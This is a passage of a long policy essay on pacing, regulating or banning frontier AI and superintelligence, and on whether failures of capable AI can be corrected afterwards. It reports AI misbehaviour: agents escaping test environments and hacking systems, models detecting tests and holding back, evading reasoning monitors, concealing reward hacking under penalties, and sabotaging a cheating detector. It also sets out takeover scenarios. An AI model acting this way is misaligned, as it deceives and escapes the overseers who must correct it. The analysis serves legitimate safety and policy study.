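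The waiting period would therefore gain a few months, and most of Amodei's year or two would have to come from his fifth principle. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next models from November to January shows that a commercially costly postponement can do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

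### What would you do with the extra time?

Amodei himself used to ask advocates of a slowdown this question. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he thought nobody had a good answer. Models could not yet deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the ways current models misbehave. Anthropic is using its six weeks to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment, and it is moving more than 100 staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to safety work. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how it wants AI to develop.

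The AI Futures Project doubts that researchers could learn to align superintelligence in a year or two. It would use that time mainly to negotiate a longer slowdown with China. It also points out that a constant cap adds most of its delay early, while models are relatively weak, and that a month gained later would be worth more because stronger AI could help with the research. But a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. In August the group's members disagreed about whether to begin strict pacing immediately, but by November Lifland wanted companies to start as soon as possible.

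Opponents answer that delay also harms people. Amodei accepts this and feels it personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Leicht thinks a complete halt would be a serious mistake because development would later resume from a worse position. Companies might also save up data and ideas while a limit is in force, then advance very quickly when it ends.

That last problem is serious, and a limit on speed alone does nothing to solve it, because a company can wait without doing any safety research. Requiring a minimum amount of safety research is a partial answer, because it ensures that companies use some of the added time for it.

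### What European law requires

No major Western government yet requires developers to get its approval before releasing a frontier model, but the EU comes closest. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of new systemic-risk models have had to notify the European Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also send the Commission a safety report, normally before release.

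The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Developers still don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can have it withdrawn afterwards.

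OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month, after their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these were internal tests. The Commission could reply that the Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a duty that would mean little if it began only at release. It could add that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world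 conditions, although that phrase refers to planned trials and does not describe an escape well.

The lawyers' argument seems stronger for a model that its developer never sold in Europe. If the agents ran on a model already on the European market, the developer had those duties anyway. Either way, a court would have to decide whether a law about products also covers what a company does with a model before it becomes a product.

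### American law and bills

The US executive order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", made its 30-day review of new models voluntary, so the government cannot use it to block a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to make testing compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act at about the same time.

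Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house, so a federal approval law would need many Republican votes.

California may act sooner through SB 27, a bill that state senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the limits would apply only to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous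 year. Both limits would begin on 1 April 2027, a date that would require a two-thirds vote in the legislature.

### Would approval catch the danger?

Amodei gives some of the best evidence that approval could fail. When Anthropic wrote detailed safety requirements for its future models, the ones that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 per cent of its compliance work, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. He cites this as a reason he opposed detailed laws before 2026. His own proposal could have the same problem, and it would be harder to fix because a company can revise its policy much faster than Congress can amend a statute. A law could reduce the problem by naming the four risks and leaving the choice of tests to the agency.

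Testing is also harder when a model recognises the test and holds back. The AI Futures Project suggests training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and searching the company's records for signs that staff taught it to underperform. Some faults may appear only when many agents work together or one works for a long time, so annawang would lengthen the testing period as models improve. Even then, a regulator learns much more from a test that finds a dangerous ability than from one that finds nothing, so approval is better at stopping clearly dangerous models than at certifying that others are safe.

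A rule about release would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not released the models involved. Such a rule could also make matters worse by giving companies a reason to keep their strongest models for internal research, where no tester would see them. This is the main reason to prefer Amodei's November proposal to his June one. But the November proposal depends on outsiders knowing what happens inside a company every day, and embedded evaluators are only beginning to learn how to find this out.

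### Who would benefit from approval

Narayanan and Kapoor object that licences protect large companies from new competitors. Exempting smaller developers partly addresses this objection. A start-up would be far below SB 27's $1 billion threshold, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal exempted smaller projects for the same reason. The objection still holds for a company that grows large enough to challenge the leaders, because the limits would start to apply just as it began to catch up.

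An official with the power to block models could use it to punish a disliked company, finding its model's risks unacceptable while approving a rival's similar model. Amodei therefore wants a clearly defined administrative process that rules out secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature, but he prefers them to letting companies judge themselves. A cap on computing power has a clear advantage here because it applies equally to every frontier company, and if officials let one exceed it, the favour would be fairly easy to detect.

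Voluntary pacing avoids the risk that officials will abuse their power, but it doesn't bind anyone who doesn't agree to it. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei proposed his speed limit, Google DeepMind attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Amodei accepts that a single company that defects could put the public at risk even if all the others behave well.

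### If China does not slow down

A national law cannot bind foreign developers, so many opponents of limits on the pace of development argue that such limits would give China the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. This is because Chinese progress depends partly on learning from American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). On this estimate, the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

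The group also argues that racing may not preserve the American lead. American companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so China might obtain each advance soon after they make it. If the companies improved their security while they slowed down, the United States could end up further ahead. This is plausible, but it requires the companies to fix their security faster than China gains from the slowdown.

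*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) relies instead on the United States having about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments. As a rough calculation, suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and caps capability research at 15 per cent, while China has one unit and uses 64 per cent for that research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. The United States would still use 1.35 units for capability research, more than twice China's 0.64.

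Parrack writes that the advantage could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies divided theirs, or if the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China broke down. If five American companies split nine units equally, each would have 1.8, and the cap would leave only 0.27 of that for capability research. A pooled Chinese project could then devote more to capability research than any one of them, even if it devoted less than all five together.

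Amodei would combine pacing with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on remote Chinese access to data centres, and measures against theft and distillation. President Trump has not followed this approach consistently. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that slowed its own companies while allowing chip sales to their rivals would lose its lead much faster.

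Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but he talks to China about AI. In September 2026, the month he hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country develops. IFP recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to write common guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

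### What China wants

China's government may not be racing to build superintelligence, though people often describe its competition with the United States that way. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. If he is right, an American slowdown would do less harm than its opponents fear. But some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing general intelligence, and the government could change its mind if they seemed close to achieving it.

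Since 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public, though officials have paid most attention to political content. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* on the Chinese news site ifeng. If those standards cover development as well as release, they could reach further than the EU's rules.

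The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to slowing down, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders would refuse even to discuss the risk.

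Amodei and Lifland disagree about what American diplomacy should aim for. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and gradually becomes too attractive to stay out of. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

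According to the AI Futures Project, if the United States alone limits the pace of development, it can gain about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades but would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to detect cheating by governments as well as companies and find undeclared chips. If the agreement collapsed, each side could immediately use its spare computing power for research, and progress might then be faster than if there had been no agreement. The group therefore wants governments to start developing verification equipment now, including devices that monitor the traffic between a data centre's chips.

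## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Pacing postpones superintelligence, but most of its supporters expect somebody to build it eventually. Supporters of prohibition think nobody should, at least until there is good reason to believe that people could control it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, up to the extinction of humanity.
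2. Nobody can yet show that people could control it.
3. Once it exists, a rule against it may be unenforceable, because the system could resist removal or somebody could copy it.
4. Nobody is entitled to expose everyone else to such a risk without first showing that it is under control.

Proponents conclude that governments should prohibit superintelligence now, before anyone builds it. The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, since someone could accept the other three and still think the benefits are worth the risk. This premise applies the strong precautionary principle only to superintelligence, which avoids the usual objection that the principle would block everything.

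Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, defend the first two premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model behaves well, but nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers, and the aims may match the trainers' wishes only in situations like those in training. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply none. They argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would have reason to gather resources and prevent interference, and they think humanity would lose the resulting conflict. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone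 will die.

The argument for a ban doesn't depend on that much certainty. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and supports a ban for that reason. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty can accept all four premises. Critics therefore have to show that the chance is negligible or that a ban would make things worse, not just that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident.

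The third premise makes the case urgent because, if it is right, a ban can work only before superintelligence is built. How far people could correct a superintelligence's failures afterwards is a separate dispute. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, and his "another" implies that there have already been warning shots. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article of his, objects that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". But governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before they came into use on the battlefield.

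### Permanent and conditional bans

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Statement has more than 133,000 signatories, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the Statement in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

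The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead make the prohibition permanent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of AI companies, opposes the act partly because its ban would be permanent and unilateral. He accepts that a pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a federal AI agency.

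Any later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but developers would have to persuade it to do so. A conditional ban would instead specify what developers have to show before the ban is lifted.

The Statement doesn't specify what evidence would meet its conditions or who would judge it. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, has suggested a standard like the one for new drugs. According to Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a summary of a debate, he wants companies to demonstrate to independent experts that the risks are acceptable relative to the benefits. That is less demanding than a broad consensus, because a panel can approve a drug that many specialists distrust. A convincing case for control would probably need at least the following:

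- Researchers can work out a model's aims from its internal workings, and still succeed when another team has deliberately hidden an aim there.
- Models accept correction and shutdown when they have a reason and an opportunity to resist, and when they cannot tell that it is a test.
- The same methods have kept working through several generations of more capable models, and researchers can explain why they should work beyond human level.
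- Most independent specialists agree, in a survey whose question and pass mark the government set beforehand.

Public support is easier to establish, for example through a referendum or a legislative vote. The scientific condition might never be met, because tests on weaker systems cannot settle how a superintelligence would behave, and some experts would reject any extrapolation from those tests. Supporters of a ban can reply that if experts still disagree, nobody has shown that the system is controllable. That position is consistent, but it means a conditional ban could become permanent.

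### Defining superintelligence in law

A criminal statute needs a more precise definition of superintelligence than a campaign does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as Sanders and Casar proposed it on 3 September, would have covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Many existing models arguably fit that description. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, a system had to beat human performance in most domains or tasks to be covered, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

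The new wording is narrower but leaves unclear whether the comparison is with an ordinary adult or with the best specialist in each field. A model could pass the first test years before the second. The bill's alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, describes what people fear. But nobody can safely test for that ability, so a court would have to rely on indirect evidence.

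According to Congress Docket's summary, a 2025 bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley uses a definition of superintelligence that requires long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance. This would exclude a system that is brilliant at answering questions but cannot act for long on its own, although a developer might be able to add that ability quickly.

Sanders and Casar deal with the uncertainty by also proposing to ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Testers can look for these traits in a model that is still far from superintelligent. Banning these traits early leaves a margin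 for error, but it also extends the ban to more ordinary AI.

### Three designs

The bill combines its ban with a pause and a licensing system. Work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations would stop immediately, and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, while California's disclosure law applies from ten times that amount. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

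Casar has also proposed a narrower ban. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and said a "skinny bill" on it should be a priority in the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Such a bill would not have to define superintelligence, because it would forbid an activity that goes on inside a few companies. But it would have to distinguish AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A law might require a person to approve each change to a new model, but an engineer could comply by approving changes without reading them. People could also still reach superintelligence, more slowly, with AI assistance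 that the law allows.

The third design is a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft likewise relies on physical equipment that inspectors can count. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

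Under the treaty, governments would trace these chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check its use. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor many smaller ones. It would also prohibit some research, because a fixed limit on computation weakens as methods improve. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 10²⁴, roughly the legal limit, in two years.

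| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Casar's "skinny bill" | MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | Recursive self-improvement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
| How long it lasts | Permanently, with a temporary pause on other advanced AI | Until people have better control of the situation | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risks |
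| Who enforces it | A new federal department, with criminal penalties | Not yet specified | Member states and an international body |
| Where it applies | The United States, which would also seek agreements abroad | The United States | All member countries |

### Whether the bill would criminalise existing AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor trait, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors state in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

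Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expects the technology to produce medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could change a model to make it legal. Some supporters might add that a model able to break into other companies' computers should be illegal.

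Reason's reading of the bill is still persuasive. A ban on possession could reach people who have downloaded an open-weight model, and nearly every chatbot can deceive someone. The sponsors could fix much of this by requiring a measured level of each ability, or by using the traits to trigger an investigation before any prohibition. Reason's objection is therefore a good argument against this bill but a weak one against prohibiting superintelligence.

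### Secret development

A ban might stop only the developers who obey it. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, mainly because they fear that China would take the lead. The bill would require the new department, with the State Department's help, to seek international agreements, but the pause would not depend on them.

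Supporters reply that a secret project would still need thousands of chips, a lot of power and skilled staff who might talk. This is convincing for a project as large as today's largest, but less so for a small one with better methods. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A treaty also has to deal with countries that refuse inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to destroy a rogue data centre if diplomacy fails, because they think the alternative is extinction. Threatening a nuclear power in this way could itself start a catastrophic war, so the treaty depends heavily on the leading AI countries joining willingly. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

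### Lost benefits

Amodei accepts that even pacing could delay cures, and a ban could delay them for much longer. Supporters of a ban answer that most of AI's benefits don't require superintelligence, and that the treaty would preserve access to current, safe AI. A conditional ban would only postpone the remaining benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently.

That answer is better for specialised systems, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein, than for general ones. General-purpose models solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, and a ban on precursor traits would probably cover their successors. Supporters therefore have to accept that loss and argue that the danger outweighs it. A strict ban would also make its own condition harder to meet, because researchers need to study advanced AI to show that it is controllable.

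### Power in the hands of the enforcer

An agency that decides who may build advanced AI would have great power over one of the world's most valuable industries. The proposed department would charter companies, monitor their systems throughout development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Its scientific board could only advise it. Officials could abuse these powers to punish a company, as they could with pre-release approval, and a government could keep the most capable systems for itself.

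Supporters can reply that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any regulator, and that a ban denies this power to everyone. This argument works only if the ban also binds governments. As the sponsors summarize it, the ban forbids any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government, so the law should name the military and the intelligence agencies. International inspectors would also help, since they could look for secret government projects as well as private ones.

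### Prospects, and preparing for failure

Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar thinks his narrower ban might attract some Republicans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders has already sided with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, against data centres. But even some groups that worry about superintelligence stop short of backing the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach". In Britain, the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026, and Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

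Rost argues that governments should attempt prevention while preparing for it to fail. He imagines a superintelligence with limited authority to govern and assesses it against six requirements, including that it be accountable, that it can be shut down, and that citizens can contest its decisions. He finds that it fails four of them. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the system's remit and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two are harder to fix, because citizens could not follow the system's reasons and would be permanently subject to a power they could not effectively challenge. Existing institutions rely on several independent checks, so one can hold when another fails. Rost finds that with a superintelligence these checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people being able to understand and oversee what it does.

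## Whether failures of very capable AI can be corrected after they happen

Supporters of a ban think a superintelligence might be impossible to correct once it exists. People who prefer to regulate after harms appear depend on being able to correct them. Learning from a failure takes four things:

1. Somebody notices it.
2. People survive it, with institutions that can still respond.
3. Somebody can identify the cause.
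4. A fix arrives before a worse failure does.

All four conditions held for the GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI identified and withdrew within days. Each of them may not hold for superintelligence.

### Would anyone notice?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), an influential essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes how correction breaks down. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if this is enough to make AI safe, people will probably survive anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it isn't enough. This is sensible advice about research, but governments can't use it to judge how likely those cases are.

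Wentworth thinks hidden problems are among the most likely reasons that correcting failures after they happen would not work. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers start writing programs that fail silently, so the messages stop but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of what it does. People systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, and training on their ratings favours those mistakes. This can happen even in weak models that don't intend to deceive anyone.

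Wentworth argues that the problems people hide at companies often come to light only in a disaster, and that no company has yet been able to cause one that killed everybody. This answers the possible objection that companies have always rewarded people for hiding problems and the world has survived.

Tests also miss dangers that nobody thinks to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and publishes the plans. The generator works perfectly, but nobody has asked whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run better, and its harm became clear only after decades of use.

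Failures are harder to notice if the system can recognise a test. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria tested digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and mutate, and eliminated any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

Language models increasingly recognise tests too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, found more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace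 tasks. That may be a real improvement, but a model's awareness of tests makes it harder to know how much of it would carry over to real work. OpenAI did detect at least some of this awareness.

Researchers can also examine a model's internals, which are harder for it to fake than good behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using this method to demonstrate misalignment, but he says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

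### Penalties that may hide misbehaviour

Developers often respond to misbehaviour by training against it. Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, treats this as a form of natural selection and asks what it selects for. In his mathematical model, an AI agent faces a series of tasks, some of them impossible. On each task it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a way its monitor catches less often, or report that the task is impossible. Training makes the action that earns the most reward more common. The developer then adds a penalty, so the agent loses its reward whenever the monitor catches it cheating.

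Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, cheating subtracts *k* from the net reward, and concealing the cheating subtracts a further *c*. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *p* and concealed cheating with a lower probability *q*. Under the penalty, the expected net reward is 1 − *p* − *k* for open cheating and 1 − *q* − *c* − *k* for concealed cheating, so concealment is the better way to cheat whenever *p* − *q* > *c*. On an impossible task, the honest alternative is to give up, which earns 0. If concealment is the better way to cheat, the penalty stops cheating on such tasks only if *q* > 1 − *c* − *k*.

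Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 30 per cent of concealed cheating, and *k* and *c* are both 0.05. The penalty reduces the value of open cheating to the agent from 0.95 to 0.05, and of concealed cheating from 0.90 to 0.60. The agent still cheats on impossible tasks but now conceals it, so the monitor flags 30 per cent of its attempts instead of 90, and the developer may believe the penalty is working. To stop the cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 90 per cent of the concealed kind. The penalty does help on tasks the agent expects to be able to do. If honest effort subtracts 0.3 from the agent's return, the agent works honestly whenever it estimates the chance that a task is impossible at below about 14 per cent.

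Other remedies work better in the model. If the developer removes the reward for all cheating, such as by repairing the faulty test that made it possible, the AI never gains by concealing it. But a developer can repair only the faults it finds. Rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible can also lead the AI to make those reports instead of cheating secretly, although in simulations of a single neural network this often failed unless the reward came before the penalty.

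Hochberg also proposes a way to tell whether the penalty has stopped the agent from cheating or taught it to hide the cheating. The developer keeps a second monitor that it never uses in training. In his main example, the share of tasks flagged by the first monitor falls about tenfold after the penalty, while the share flagged by the second settles at six times the first monitor's new level. The gap suggests that the agent is still cheating. But if the two monitors agree, the agent may have learned to evade both.

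Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs of two small language models. In those runs, the original researchers had used a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, to find signs of deception, which they penalised. The final deception score was low in 119 runs, but in 75 of those, the model's pass rate on the coding test it could see was more than ten percentage points higher than on the full set. A second check, which used the original model to read the same output, rejected 52 of the 119 runs, but 33 of the remaining 67 still had the gap.

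The runs show that a low deception score is poor evidence of good behaviour, but they do not show that penalties cause concealment. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in only 13 of 90 with the heaviest penalty. A gap can also arise without deliberate cheating. Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether his payoff conditions apply to training real language models.

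An earlier experiment he cites is more direct evidence. A reasoning model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating, and after prolonged training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. OpenAI says this risk is why it leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag something during training.

### Would people survive the failure?

In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that MIRI later published in a revised form, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI operates at a level of intelligence where wrong aims would kill everyone. Nobody would be left to correct a failure at that point. He accepts that developers can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand. He also doubts that the problem is impossible in principle, and thinks that with a century and unlimited retries researchers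 would work out which ideas succeed.

Yudkowsky also thinks tests of weaker systems will be misleadingly reassuring. Some problems appear only when a system is very capable, for example when it first has a real opportunity to overpower people. Others may return after an early patch seemed to fix them. Researchers could try to provoke these problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in a much more capable system.

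Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that the first critical try has to succeed with the claim that researchers can learn little about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano agrees with the first claim but not the second. Since Yudkowsky allows for some learning, they mainly disagree about how well the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems.

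Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that methods for correcting today's models will carry over reliably to superhuman ones. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human level, because people will no longer understand the work they are rewarding. None of today's data comes from beyond that point. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had become fairly good at avoiding racism when it answered factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it wrote horrible racist poems. Irving agreed with the interviewer that more capable models might generalise better, but said that developers should not count on it as much as they do.

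Irving had the same disagreement with Dario Amodei in about 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. Amodei now stresses how much researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, and experiments at his company, Anthropic, support him. In one that Hochberg describes, models learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began misbehaving in other ways. In 12 per cent of trials, the main model tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. The researchers did not need a disaster or a superintelligence to discover this behaviour, or to find that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the misbehaviour from spreading.

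But the same study gives Irving some support. Standard safety training made the models behave well in chat-like conversations, but they remained misaligned when acting as agents. Researchers who had tested only the chats would have thought the training had worked.

The case for expecting enough warning is strongest if progress is gradual. Each model would then be only slightly more capable than the one before, so the last safe model should have nearly the same faults as the first dangerous one. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a moderately powerful AI that usually accepts correction and refine it until it always does. It still describes trying to build a superintelligence of this kind as reckless and likely to fail.

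Gradual progress in ability doesn't guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. A model that would seize control if it could has a reason to behave well until it expects to succeed. It might misjudge its chances and try too early, in which case people could survive the attempt and treat it as a warning, but nobody can rely on that happening.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (*TIME*), Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the figure is precise; it reflects how many basic disputes about AI are still open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause development now.

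Irving's case for acting before the disputes are settled would be much the same if the probability of the danger were 10 per cent. Henry reports that Christiano made a similar point in a lecture in Toronto, saying the danger was plausible enough to prepare for whether its probability was 5, 50 or 90 per cent. But preparing is a much smaller step than pausing, and a pause is harder to justify when the probability is lower.

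In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano estimated that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He expects better grading of models' work and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, but spoke in the interview as a private citizen.

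### Could anyone identify the cause?

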